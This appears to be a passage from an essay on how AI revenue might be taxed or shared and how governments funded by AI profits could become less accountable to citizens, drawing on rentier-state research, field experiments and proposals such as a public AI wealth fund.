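The robot tax is easy to collect, because a robot has to be in Britain to work there. But anyone can build robots, so competition leaves their owners little rent to tax. The ownership column matters more for economic leverage. The foreign company uses its rent to buy British firms, so any tax on that rent leaves it less to buy them with. Paying the proceeds to residents also reduces inequality the most.

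These numbers are meant to illustrate a mechanism, not to forecast. Wossnig chose the size of the rent for illustration, and the leading AI companies are losing money and don't expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. The main version of the model has no trade in goods, so the foreign owner can spend its rent only on British assets, which exaggerates the loss of ownership. The tax rates in the model are also high by current standards. Britain's levy on digital services is 2%, though on a different base, and tax treaties usually cap withholding somewhere between low single digits and the mid-teens. At 10%, the withholding tax would raise about 1.3% of output. But the rent could double to a quarter of output if AI takes over whole jobs, and Wossnig finds that the ranking of the taxes holds for different sizes of rent.

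Wossnig counts token taxes among those that largely fail to capture economic rent. That is fair for a fixed charge on tokens or computing, but probably too harsh for the surcharge Irwin and colleagues describe. Their surcharge is a percentage of the price, charged in the customer's country, so it would work much like the levy on AI revenue if it covered business customers.

Competition between countries limits all of these taxes, but in different ways. If the United States taxes its AI companies wherever they sell, they have a reason to leave, and customers have a reason to buy from foreign rivals. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that innovative firms tend to move to places with lower tax rates. A tax on sales inside a country avoids much of this problem, since a foreign company pays it on the same terms as a local one and can avoid it only by giving up its customers there.

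Retaliation is then the bigger worry. When several European countries taxed the digital revenues of mostly American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Small countries that import their AI have the most to gain from such a tax but are least able to defend it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that they act as a bloc, and point to the EU, which passed its data protection law and its AI Act over American opposition. A bloc would be harder to pressure, but its members would have to agree on a rate, and any of them could attract AI business by holding out for a lower one.

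The United States has an easier problem in one respect, because the rent stays in the country and the owners are residents. Wossnig finds that ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains can reach the rent there.

### Half the shares

The most ambitious American proposal would take shares instead of cash. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing hardware for AI or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to give the government a 50% stake in the company. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a free-market think tank, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more for the government, which would halve the existing owners'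 stake. The company would owe the government more shares whenever it issued new ones, including those it gives to staff. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

Seven commissioners would run the resulting fund. The president would choose them from congressional leaders' lists, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and name as many directors as those shares allow. The directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

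This is fairly strong economic leverage. With half the votes, the commissioners could block most decisions at a shareholders' meeting, though they would need other shareholders' help to pass one. But it differs from the leverage workers lose, which they can use by deciding among themselves to strike. Under this bill, a citizen can't vote or sell a share, or refuse anything. Any influence goes through the president and Congress, so people's economic leverage would depend on a government that would itself profit from AI.

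The votes would also be in the wrong companies for some purposes. The fund would own half of the firms that sell AI, but no share of a bank or hospital that uses it to replace people. At best, the commissioners could change the terms on which AI companies sell to such customers.

The bill's supporters stress the dividend. Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for roughly 340 million people. But the U.S. Senate text authorises Congress to spend the 5%, minus the fund's costs, on any mix of direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment, so it doesn't guarantee anyone a payment.

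It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The fund would receive only shares and any income or gains from them, and under the bill no payout may require selling the shares. If the $350 billion came from company dividends, the other shareholders would get the same amount on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. That is a long way off for an industry whose leading firms are still losing money. The $7 trillion is uncertain too. If investors valued these companies 30% lower because the government now controlled half the votes, the payment would fall to about $720.

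Even at the full amount, $1,000 a year doesn't replace a wage. Paying everyone $20,000 a year at the same 5% rate would require a fund of about $136 trillion. Such payments can also be unsteady. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. But the bill's dividend would rise with the value of the AI companies, so it has a better chance of protecting purchasing power than a fixed payment.

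Wossnig's simulation suggests that public ownership alone may not pay for a universal income. In one scenario, the state owned a share of the capital and promised everyone an income, but taxed incomes at only 15%, and its debts grew without limit. Governments in the model stayed solvent when they taxed enough, regardless of what they owned.

The American Action Forum objects mainly on political grounds. It argues that directors would answer to the government's goals, and that firms selling to an AI company might compete on their relationship with the White House instead of the quality of their products. AI companies could also use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. The multi-member commission and the limits on firing its members offer some protection against government influence over the companies, but little against this lobbying, because a fund that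 depends on AI profits would benefit from less competition. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", also warned against nationalisation.

The think tank also worries that one owner with seats on every board would lead rival companies to act together. The bill forbids the commissioners to vote in ways that coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the directors have the same goals. The ban might also block coordination that would help prevent disempowerment. An owner of half the industry could ask every firm at once to keep people in charge, so that none lost business to a rival that didn't.

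### A smaller stake, by agreement

President Trump and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have discussed a voluntary version, in which AI companies would donate shares to the government. Fortune (2026) reported industry estimates of 1% to 5%, and OpenAI later floated 5%, according to Tom's Hardware. Altman told Sanders that he wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't support 50% (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ...*).

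If $7 trillion buys half of these companies, they are worth $14 trillion, and a 5% stake is worth $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that stake each year would give each person about $100, and a 1% stake would give each person about $20. Both figures assume that every company joins, but the others hadn't joined when OpenAI made its offer.

Officials also disagree about who would hold the shares. Fortune (2026) reported later in June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the new investment accounts for children. A future Congress would find it harder to take shares from personal accounts than from a national fund. But even if the shares carried votes, the accounts would spread them so thinly that nobody could use them to influence a company.

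A small stake could still affect the government's judgement. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest when it decides whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. OpenAI is also less free to refuse officials a gift of shares when it needs their goodwill to sell its product. News of the talks came six days after OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

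Neither plan is close to happening. The Sanders bill went to committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's legislation-tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), shows no progress since. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. In early July, Axios described the talks about the voluntary stake as very preliminary.

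### The case for worker power instead

All of these plans let employers replace people and then share out some of the proceeds. On the rival view, people keep their leverage only if employers still need them, so protecting that leverage is a job for labour law and trade unions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whom Irwin and colleagues cite, argue that new technology makes most people better off only if it makes an additional worker more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

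Irwin and colleagues' best-known evidence is from the early Industrial Revolution. Between about 1790 and 1830, output per British worker grew quickly while real wages stagnated. They blame the stagnation on weavers' lack of bargaining power. Robert Allen, the economic historian whose figures they use, puts more weight on how technology and investment affected profits, so the episode doesn't settle how much unions could have done.

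Suppose a bank pays an analyst $60,000 for work worth $200,000 to it, and an AI system could do the same work for $10,000. Apart from the trouble of switching, the bank has no reason to pay the analyst more than $10,000. A 10% tax on the AI raises that limit to $11,000, and it would take a 500% tax to raise it to $60,000. If the law instead requires a qualified person to do the analysis, the bank has no alternative, and a strike by its analysts once again puts the whole $200,000 at risk. Such a requirement therefore protects the power to withhold labour better than any tax a government is likely to pass, which counts against the matching claim.

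But labour law has gaps that money can fill. It protects people who have jobs, and the clearest losses so far are among young people whom employers may never hire. They have no work to withhold, and a union of existing staff may not fight hard for them. Employers can also comply in name only, by paying one person to approve hundreds of AI decisions an hour. If customers can buy the same analysis from a country without the rule, the bank may lose both the business and the analysts.

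Some writers and artists are trying to withhold their work as training data. Faivre and Cen describe data unions and licence negotiations meant to make AI companies pay for the work they train on. An individual has almost no power, since even a hundred novels would make up less than a millionth of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. A union of most working writers would have more power, at least over new work. It couldn't remove what existing models have learned, and Faivre and Cen note that one American court has held that training on copyrighted books was fair use.

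A government could combine a revenue tax with a law that keeps people necessary in places where a strike has real force, such as hospitals, courts and power grids. The tax would support people the law doesn't cover. Gunningham and Sinclair warn against using a price and a command on the same behaviour, but here the two could serve separate purposes. The law is more urgent, though, because workers have to win it while their strikes still cause disruption. A legislature can introduce the tax after employers have replaced most of their staff, provided it still wants to.

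## Does a state funded by AI profits answer less to its citizens?

A government that taxes AI companies and pays the money to citizens can replace lost wages, but only as long as it chooses to. If AI also does the work of officials and soldiers, citizens have little left to withhold from the government, while it gains power over their incomes.

Kulveit and colleagues give public payments funded by AI profits as an example of a measure that shifts the problem of disempowerment from the economy to the state. Someone who lives on a monthly public payment may hesitate to join a protest if officials can stop the payment.

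Research on oil states and on taxpayers gives some idea of how large this spillover is, and of what might reduce it.

### From oil money to AI money

This worry predates AI. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani published an influential account of rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rents and tax their citizens' work very little. As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the theory, people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and rulers with oil money can buy the loyalty of the groups they most need, such as the army and the social elite.

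The theory reverses a familiar account of how European parliaments won their powers. Rulers asked their subjects for taxes to fund wars, and the subjects held out until they got a say in government. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) traces the slogan "no taxation without representation" to the Boston clergyman Jonathan Mayhew in 1750. It also cites Bates and Lien's argument that taxpayers can get a better bargain if they can easily move their assets out of the ruler's reach.

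That argument raises a problem for a state funded by AI profits. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can threaten to leave the country, so the government would still have to bargain with a taxpayer, but it would be bargaining with the company rather than with its citizens.

In their online essay *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply rentier theory to AI. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A government that taxes wages has a reason to build schools and roads, because educated people with good transport earn more. If AI does the work, building them no longer raises tax revenue in this way. Parents may always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine doubt that anyone with money would still have a reason to pay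 for the schools.

They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They write that the curse is taking hold when rich countries' revenue starts to look more like this. But Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, and their governments treat citizens very differently, so the share is a poor warning sign unless someone also looks at the institutions that control the money.

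The rentier argument combines two mechanisms. Citizens may demand less from a government that doesn't tax them, and a government that doesn't need citizens may ignore what they demand. A remedy could easily fix one without fixing the other, so it helps to consider the evidence on each separately.

### Do people demand less when nobody taxes them?

The best evidence that taxes make people more demanding comes from Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax and randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods to start with. In the chosen neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and almost none did.

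Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared the two groups. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid the tax from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made residents about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or hand in a written evaluation of the government. This 31% increase implies a rise from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income. These measurements came an average of eight months after the collectors' visit, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

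People on the register were more likely to take part, but those who paid the tax were no more likely to do so than those who didn't. Most comments at the meetings were demands for better services or more inclusive politics in return for paying in future. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that bargaining fits the evidence best. The campaign gave residents a tax they could refuse to pay. It may also have persuaded some that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so worth lobbying.

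*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) tested the comparison with oil money more directly, in a smaller experiment in Indonesia. It involved 1,863 adults in 93 villages in Blora, a district rich in oil and gas. One group received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) for taking part, then had to hand over 4,000 as a simulated tax to the district government. The other group received 10,000 and paid no tax. A canvasser then laid out 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person, of which 4,000 was the participants' own money in the taxed group, while 8,000 stood for revenue from oil, gas and central government transfers in the other.

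The tax made people 5 points more willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to send a postcard telling the district government to do a better job. But it didn't raise the total number of people who returned a postcard, which required walking about ten minutes to a mailbox. The tax seems to have affected what people wanted to tell the government more than their willingness to make the effort.

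These results have held up fairly well. A 2022 attempt to reproduce them by rerunning the published analysis with Paler's own data and code reproduced seven of eight claims, four of them only approximately. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, misleadingly counts this attempt, the only one it lists, as failed. The attempt checked only the calculations, and the atlas lists no repeat of the experiment with new people.

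The strongest evidence against the theory comes from much larger samples. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues interviewed 3,653 people in Ghana and 3,186 in Uganda. Interviewers told each person that the government would soon receive a large sum, and varied whether it would come from taxes, oil or foreign aid. They invited people to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, and donate part of their interview fee to watchdog groups. More than half signed in their own names, and around half donated. The source of the money made no difference. *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), the published version, suggests this is because value-added taxes hide what people pay and many people feel they own oil and aid money anyway.

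About 30% of participants couldn't recall which source the interviewer had named, and people told about taxes forgot more often. The result was the same among those who remembered, so a more likely reason for the conflict with the other studies is that hearing a sentence about future taxes is a much weaker experience than handing over cash or finding a tax number on the wall of the house.

In the experiments reported in *Owning It* (De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020), 1,032 people in Kampala played citizens in a game. A leader divided a fund of 10 units between themselves and the citizen. Before seeing the split, the citizen named the smallest share they would accept, and if the leader gave less, the citizen paid 1 unit to make the leader lose 4. Citizens who had paid half their earnings into the fund as tax demanded about 0.4 units more than citizens whose leader got the fund from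 oil, aid or an unnamed grant.

Even without a tax, citizens demanded about 0.4 units more when an interviewer told them that 5 of the 10 units of oil money belonged to them personally. Telling them that oil money was meant to belong to all Ugandans had almost no effect. Citizens of a state funded by AI revenue might therefore keep demanding a lot if each of them thinks of a definite part of the money as their own. On this evidence, the lack of taxation is a modest and partly fixable problem for the political channel.

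### Do governments with oil money yield less?

Citizens gain from making demands only if the government has a reason to meet them. Suppose a government has a budget of $100 billion, of which $60 billion comes from taxes on people's work and spending. Citizens make a demand that would cost $10 billion to meet, and refusing it would provoke strikes and tax evasion that cut revenue from those taxes by a fifth. Refusing would cost the government $12 billion, so it gives in. If AI companies instead supply most of the budget and ordinary people only $6 billion, the same unrest would cost $1.2 billion, and the government could afford to refuse.

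Elections can make up the difference. If staying in office is worth $50 billion to the people in power, and refusing makes them 20 percentage points more likely to lose, then refusing costs them an extra $10 billion on average, and they give in again. More revenue also makes office more valuable. If it is worth $100 billion, the same added risk of losing costs them $20 billion, but they are also twice as tempted to rig the vote.

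Researchers have very little experimental evidence on how politicians respond. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues put the same statements to about 500 current and former members of parliament in Ghana and Uganda, who didn't think tax money was more likely to benefit the public than oil or aid money. This counts somewhat against the idea that taxes discipline a government, though it measures politicians' beliefs rather than their actions.

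The rest of the evidence comes from comparing countries, and experts disagree about it. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, object that earlier studies mostly compared countries over fairly short periods. Oil countries may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Bad government may also cause reliance on oil, by failing to build other industries. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals undermine democracy.

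Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced curse from about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments captured it in the 1970s. Oil wealth then began to block transitions to democracy, because rulers now had the money.

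If Andersen and Ross are right, the matching claim has a problem. A country where private or foreign owners keep the AI profits is like an oil-producing country before the 1970s. Taxes on those profits, or a large public stake in the companies, would move the money to the government, and Andersen and Ross blame that same change for keeping dictatorships from becoming democracies. Their finding is weaker evidence about countries that already have free elections.

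Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. It invests its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its living standards are among the highest in the world. Drago and Laine credit its institutions and quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on why other countries may struggle to copy it. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, little corruption and a watchful press. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

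Alaska, which pays its residents an unsteady oil dividend, was also a democracy before most of its oil money arrived. It is a weak test of rentier theory because it is one state in a larger country whose federal government gets most of its revenue from ordinary taxes.

Autocracies with similar oil income have used it very differently. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. Early childhood deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they face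 a credible threat of revolt.

Omanis gained a great deal from that spending, but it didn't give them a vote on who governed. A ruler can keep the peace by funding clinics and still ignore what citizens want. If AI revenue had the same effect as Oman's oil, people might live long and comfortable lives and still be disempowered.

### How far is oil a guide to AI?

Oil states that don't need taxpayers still need loyal soldiers and officials, and workers to run the wells and ports. Norway gets about 70% of its state revenue from sources other than oil, and most of its economy runs on its citizens' work. Its success shows that a government can receive enormous rents and stay responsive while it needs its people, but no country has shown what happens when a government doesn't need them.

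Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil for this reason, and because AI keeps improving and won't run out. They note that Saudi Arabia has loosened some restrictions on women while trying to build other industries before demand for its oil declines. A government with AI revenue wouldn't need to prepare for such a decline. They also think AI would remove the threat of revolt, and that threat seems to have made Oman's ruler generous. Kulveit and colleagues give the related example of South Korea and Taiwan, which had no oil. Both were autocracies that invested in education because their economies needed skilled workers, and that investment helped turn them into democracies within two generations. An autocrat with capable AI would have less reason to invest in education.

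The comparison with oil is too gloomy in one respect. Many of the countries in the oil studies were poor dictatorships when oil money arrived, while several of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are old democracies. Masi and Ricciuti's result suggests that this difference matters a lot. But democratic institutions protect a country only while they last, and AI would put them under pressure that oil never put on Norway's.

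The experiments also have limits as a guide to AI's effects. Weigel studied people whom the state was taxing for the first time, whereas AI would end tax payments by people who had paid all their working lives. They might keep the habits of a taxpayer for years, but their children might never acquire them. In Blora, 93% of households had paid some tax in the previous year, so Paler compared two groups of taxpayers, one of which had just been sharply reminded of paying tax. A population that had never paid any tax could be more passive than either group.

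It is also unclear how much of the harm redistribution itself would cause. If AI takes over most work, tax revenue from wages falls whether or not the government taxes AI companies, and the army and civil service can automate either way. Leaving AI profits untaxed would make the government poorer and citizens poorer still, and give the companies even more influence over both, without making citizens necessary again. Redistribution adds a richer government and a population that relies on its payments. That spillover is smaller than the whole decline in political responsiveness, and Kulveit and colleagues' example doesn't separate the two.

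How AI profits affect a state's accountability to its citizens depends on the country. In a dictatorship, the added money may be decisive, since it pays for the police and the loyalty of generals. In a democracy with honest elections, public payments to citizens could even strengthen voters, because people with neither wages nor public income would struggle to organise.

### Could dividends, shares or wider taxes reduce the spillover?

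A regular dividend might at least keep people interested in where the money goes. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues tested a version of this idea in a survey of 2,514 Ugandans. Interviewers worked out how much aid or oil money each household would have received over the past ten years if the government had shared it equally, much as Alaska shares its oil income, and asked people to plan how they would have spent it. The exercise raised household heads' feeling that the money was theirs by about 0.3 standard deviations, a fair-sized change. But it had almost no overall effect on what they did when offered the chance to donate to an anti-corruption group, send a message to a national official or pay for more information.

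People who began with little faith in their own political influence became somewhat more active, although the evidence was weak. Those who began with more faith became slightly less active, if they changed at all. The team suspects that learning how much money they had missed out on discouraged some people. A real dividend might work better than an imaginary one, but the survey gives no reason to count on that.

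A national AI fund that belongs to "the people" as a whole, like the one in the Sanders bill, resembles the statement that failed in the Kampala game, which was that oil is for all Ugandans. That should worry anyone planning such a fund. Accounts in each citizen's name are closer to the statement that worked. Politicians may already know that this wording matters, as Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has publicly called the country's reserves "my oil".

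Some economists would go further and pay out oil revenue to citizens, then tax part of it back. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues mention this proposal in passing, and the Kananga results suggest it could raise participation even if few people paid. But it would give citizens little power over the government, because the state could recover unpaid tax by reducing their payments. Suppose the state pays everyone $1,000 a month and taxes back $300. If citizens who are angry about a new law refuse to pay the $300, the state can cut their payment to $700. In Kananga, the residents' threat worked because they already held the money and the province had to collect it from them.

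Individual ownership of AI companies would partly solve that problem. If citizens owned shares and the companies paid them directly, a government that wanted some of the money would have to get it from them. But it could also tax the companies before they paid dividends, which would be easier and leave citizens with no payment to withhold. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it, and Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz on the possibility of people becoming too weak to defend their property rights. They also cite Millidge's cautionary example of England's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares in today's AI companies could similarly lose their importance if new companies overtook them.

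Keeping most citizens in the tax system would be cheaper. The tax would have to be visible, because people are unlikely to demand much in return for a tax they don't notice. A token tax hidden in the price of a chatbot subscription would probably do no more for participation than value-added tax seems to do in Ghana and Uganda. A small annual bill, with a statement of what the government spent, might do more. The bill needn't be large, since the Kananga campaign had its effect on participation even though property tax made up just under 5% of the province's revenue.

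Seeing how a government spends its money may matter to citizens as much as being taxed. Paler also showed half of the participants in Blora how the district had spent its budget, of which only about 30% went on programmes and services for citizens. This raised by 44 percentage points the share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed. People who had paid no simulated tax reacted about as strongly as those who had, and the information moved them to act at least as much. Publishing clear accounts of AI revenue could therefore make up for some of the public attention that a government loses when it stops taxing wages.

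All of these measures mainly affect what citizens demand. A small tax bill gives people a reason to complain, but a government that gets 95% of its money from AI companies can survive without the other 5%. The tax would give citizens back some leverage only if it paid for something the government couldn't do without and couldn't fund another way. A constitution might allow only citizens' taxes to pay for the police and the army. The government would then need its people's money again, at least as long as it obeyed the constitution.

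## Can law keep a government responsive when it no longer needs its people's work?

Most serious proposals for protecting the political channel are laws, such as a rule that only citizens' taxes may pay for the police. The matching claim is strongest here, because only law settles who may vote and lets citizens make a minister answer to them in court. The other modalities have trouble constraining a government. A tax on a ministry for every clerk it replaced with AI, for example, would just return money to the treasury it came from. Norms among officials matter a great deal, but a new minister can dismiss the officials who hold them unless a law protects their jobs.

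The trouble is that the government being restrained also writes the laws and employs the people who enforce them.

### What the law can require

The mandatory human oversight that Kulveit and colleagues propose would protect people's ability to refuse orders in policing and the army. Suppose a ruler gives an unlawful order, and each person whose consent it needs has a 10% chance of refusing. If it needs one person, the order goes through nine times in ten. If it needs ten people, it goes through about a third of the time, and if it needs 50, about once in 200. A law that keeps "a human in the loop" therefore achieves little if it requires only one person's consent. These figures also depend on people deciding independently, which a ruler who promotes loyal officers will try to prevent. A better rule would divide the decision among people with different superiors, such as a police officer,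 a prosecutor and a judge.

Human decisions in administration also give the courts something to examine. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) notes that American public law presupposes human decision-makers. Judges ask whether an official had the authority to decide and gave reasons. If an AI system applies a rule and then writes the justification, the judge may be reading a plausible text that had nothing to do with the outcome.

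People can't challenge an automated decision they don't know about, so disclosing government AI use protects their ability to object. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI participates in legal processes, policymaking and the security forces. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it. Some citizens would probably use this information, since budget figures in the Indonesian experiment motivated people at least as much as a tax did. But a list of AI systems means less to most people than a list of what their district spent, and checking what those systems do may require more AI.

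Limits on political money protect lawmakers from depending on the companies they regulate. In the United States, Congress can require donors to disclose their identities, but it can't cap independent election spending because the Supreme Court treats that spending as protected speech.

Kulveit and colleagues also call for democratic procedures that are faster, more representative and more robust. It might be worth copying the US Constitution's rule that Congress cannot fund the army for more than two years at a time, which means a president who wants an army has to keep asking for it. A legislature could authorise police drones or automated benefit decisions on the same terms, so that the authority would expire unless lawmakers renewed it. But lawmakers could not credibly threaten to let it expire if the state no longer had anyone who could do the work by hand. The government would have to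 keep some trained staff in reserve, which would cost money and look wasteful until they were needed.

### Why promises fail once the threat has passed

All of these rules depend on someone making the government comply. Suppose a court tells a ministry to restore benefits to 10,000 people, and the minister doesn't want to. Today the minister has to find staff who are willing to ignore a judge, and any of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If an AI system makes the payments and takes instructions only from the minister, the minister can block them alone. Kulveit and colleagues see this as part of AI's appeal to governments, because AI systems don't build up independent power or defy orders out of conviction as long as officials can control them.

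A ruler can promise anything today, but has no reason to keep the promise later if nobody can enforce it. Economists call this a commitment problem. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses it to explain why Britain's elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 to people who could be expected to tax it, when it could have bought peace with handouts and kept its power. Taxes did rise, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927.

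In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that can seize the economy, but only by destroying part of it. Revolt is a real option only in some years, and in those years the rulers can give the majority money or the vote. Everyone knows the rulers will stop the money once the danger passes, whereas a majority with the vote can still set taxes itself.

For example, suppose rulers can afford transfers worth 10 a year to citizens but pay them only when revolt is possible, and a revolt would gain citizens 6 a year after the damage it caused. If revolt is possible in only one year in ten, transfers average 1 a year, and patient citizens won't settle for them without the prospect of a vote. If revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, transfers average 8, which is more than a revolt would bring, so the rulers can keep power by paying. A well-organised population may therefore get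 welfare instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

AI could take the economy outside both of these cases. If surveillance and autonomous weapons make revolt hopeless in every year, citizens can't threaten it, and rulers have no need to offer them money or votes. In the model, even a rare threat of revolt can win people the vote, but they get nothing if there is no threat.

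People in today's democracies already have the vote, so the important part of the model for them is its assumption that rulers can't take the vote back once they have granted it. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes harder once political parties exist. Much of that difficulty has come from party members who protest, officials who won't cooperate and soldiers who won't shoot, and AI reduces it.

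How far this should worry us depends on why elites gave up power. Fear seems to have played a part. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But elites may also have changed their values, or one faction may have wanted new voters on its side. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that such motives contributed, especially to votes for women, but they treat the threat of revolution as the main reason the poor got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. To the extent that elites acted from conviction, democracy could survive without the threat of revolution.

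People may also fail to revolt while they still can. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) models why capitalism has survived so many crises. In the model, people join a revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and the opportunity closes within roughly four to nine years as they get used to being poorer. They also need to know that others will join, which is harder to tell from a personalised feed than from a crowded square. The model rests on ten assumptions, some of them bold, but it suggests that people who slowly lose influence because of AI, while their incomes rise, may never revolt.

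A law that requires human soldiers and officials has the advantage over other promises of keeping in place the people who could enforce it. The timing of such a law matters more than its exact wording. An army of citizens can object to its own replacement, but once the government has replaced it, a court that orders its return has nobody to enforce the order.

### Which written rights change what governments do

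If governments always ignored inconvenient laws, timing wouldn't matter either. The best evidence on whether they do comes from *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) by legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, who studied whether governments treat people better after adding a right to the constitution.

In *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg describe how they recorded the rights in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. Written rights became far more common over that period, with a country at the tenth percentile having 4 in 1946 and 24 in 2016. They chose eight rights and tested each with a series of increasingly demanding comparisons.

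Countries with a constitutional right to form a union treated unions slightly better than countries without one, but the two groups differ in many other ways. So Chilton and Versteeg compared the same countries in the five years before and after they added the right, and found that treatment improved. They then compared these countries with others that had left the right unchanged over the same eleven years, where workers' rights were slowly getting worse. The relationship also held when they controlled for other factors.

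Adding the right to form political parties or freedom of religion to a constitution also changed what the government did. Adding free speech, freedom of movement, a ban on torture, or the right to education or health care made little difference.

Chilton and Versteeg, in *Our Theory on How Rights Matter in a Nutshell*, explain the difference by who defends each right. To punish a government, citizens have to agree that it has overstepped its limits, and then enough of them have to act together. Unions, parties and religious groups can persuade their members that it has, and mobilise them to respond. They also have a selfish reason to do so, since their own survival is at stake. A person tortured by the police has no such organisation by default.

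Public opinion is a weak check on a government that violates the constitution. *Empirical Constitutional Studies* (Dyevre, 2023), a review of Chilton and Versteeg's book, describes two of their survey experiments. In one, they told some Turkish respondents that their government's ban on Wikipedia violated the constitution. In the other, they told some Americans that torturing terrorist suspects violated the Bill of Rights. Support for both policies barely changed.

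Dyevre notes that the evidence is observational, that other researchers have yet to replicate it, and that the book leaves out several important rights, including those to property and a fair trial. The link may also not be causal. For example, a union movement that is growing stronger could win both a constitutional clause and better treatment from the government, even if the clause did nothing. But the same pattern appears in three very different kinds of organisation, which makes it hard to dismiss.

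A "right to a human decision" looks much like the rights that failed. Someone whose benefits an AI system has cut is usually alone, may not know what happened, and has no reason to meet others in the same position. The law would probably do more if it also gave the right to organisations, for example by letting civil service unions, bar associations or political parties sue whenever a government automates a decision without authority. A rule requiring human judges also creates a profession with an interest in defending that rule.

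Unions could strike throughout the period Chilton and Versteeg studied, but if nobody needs their members' work, they may be much weaker defenders than the data suggest. Parties and religious groups rely more on numbers and loyalty, so they might remain effective for longer.

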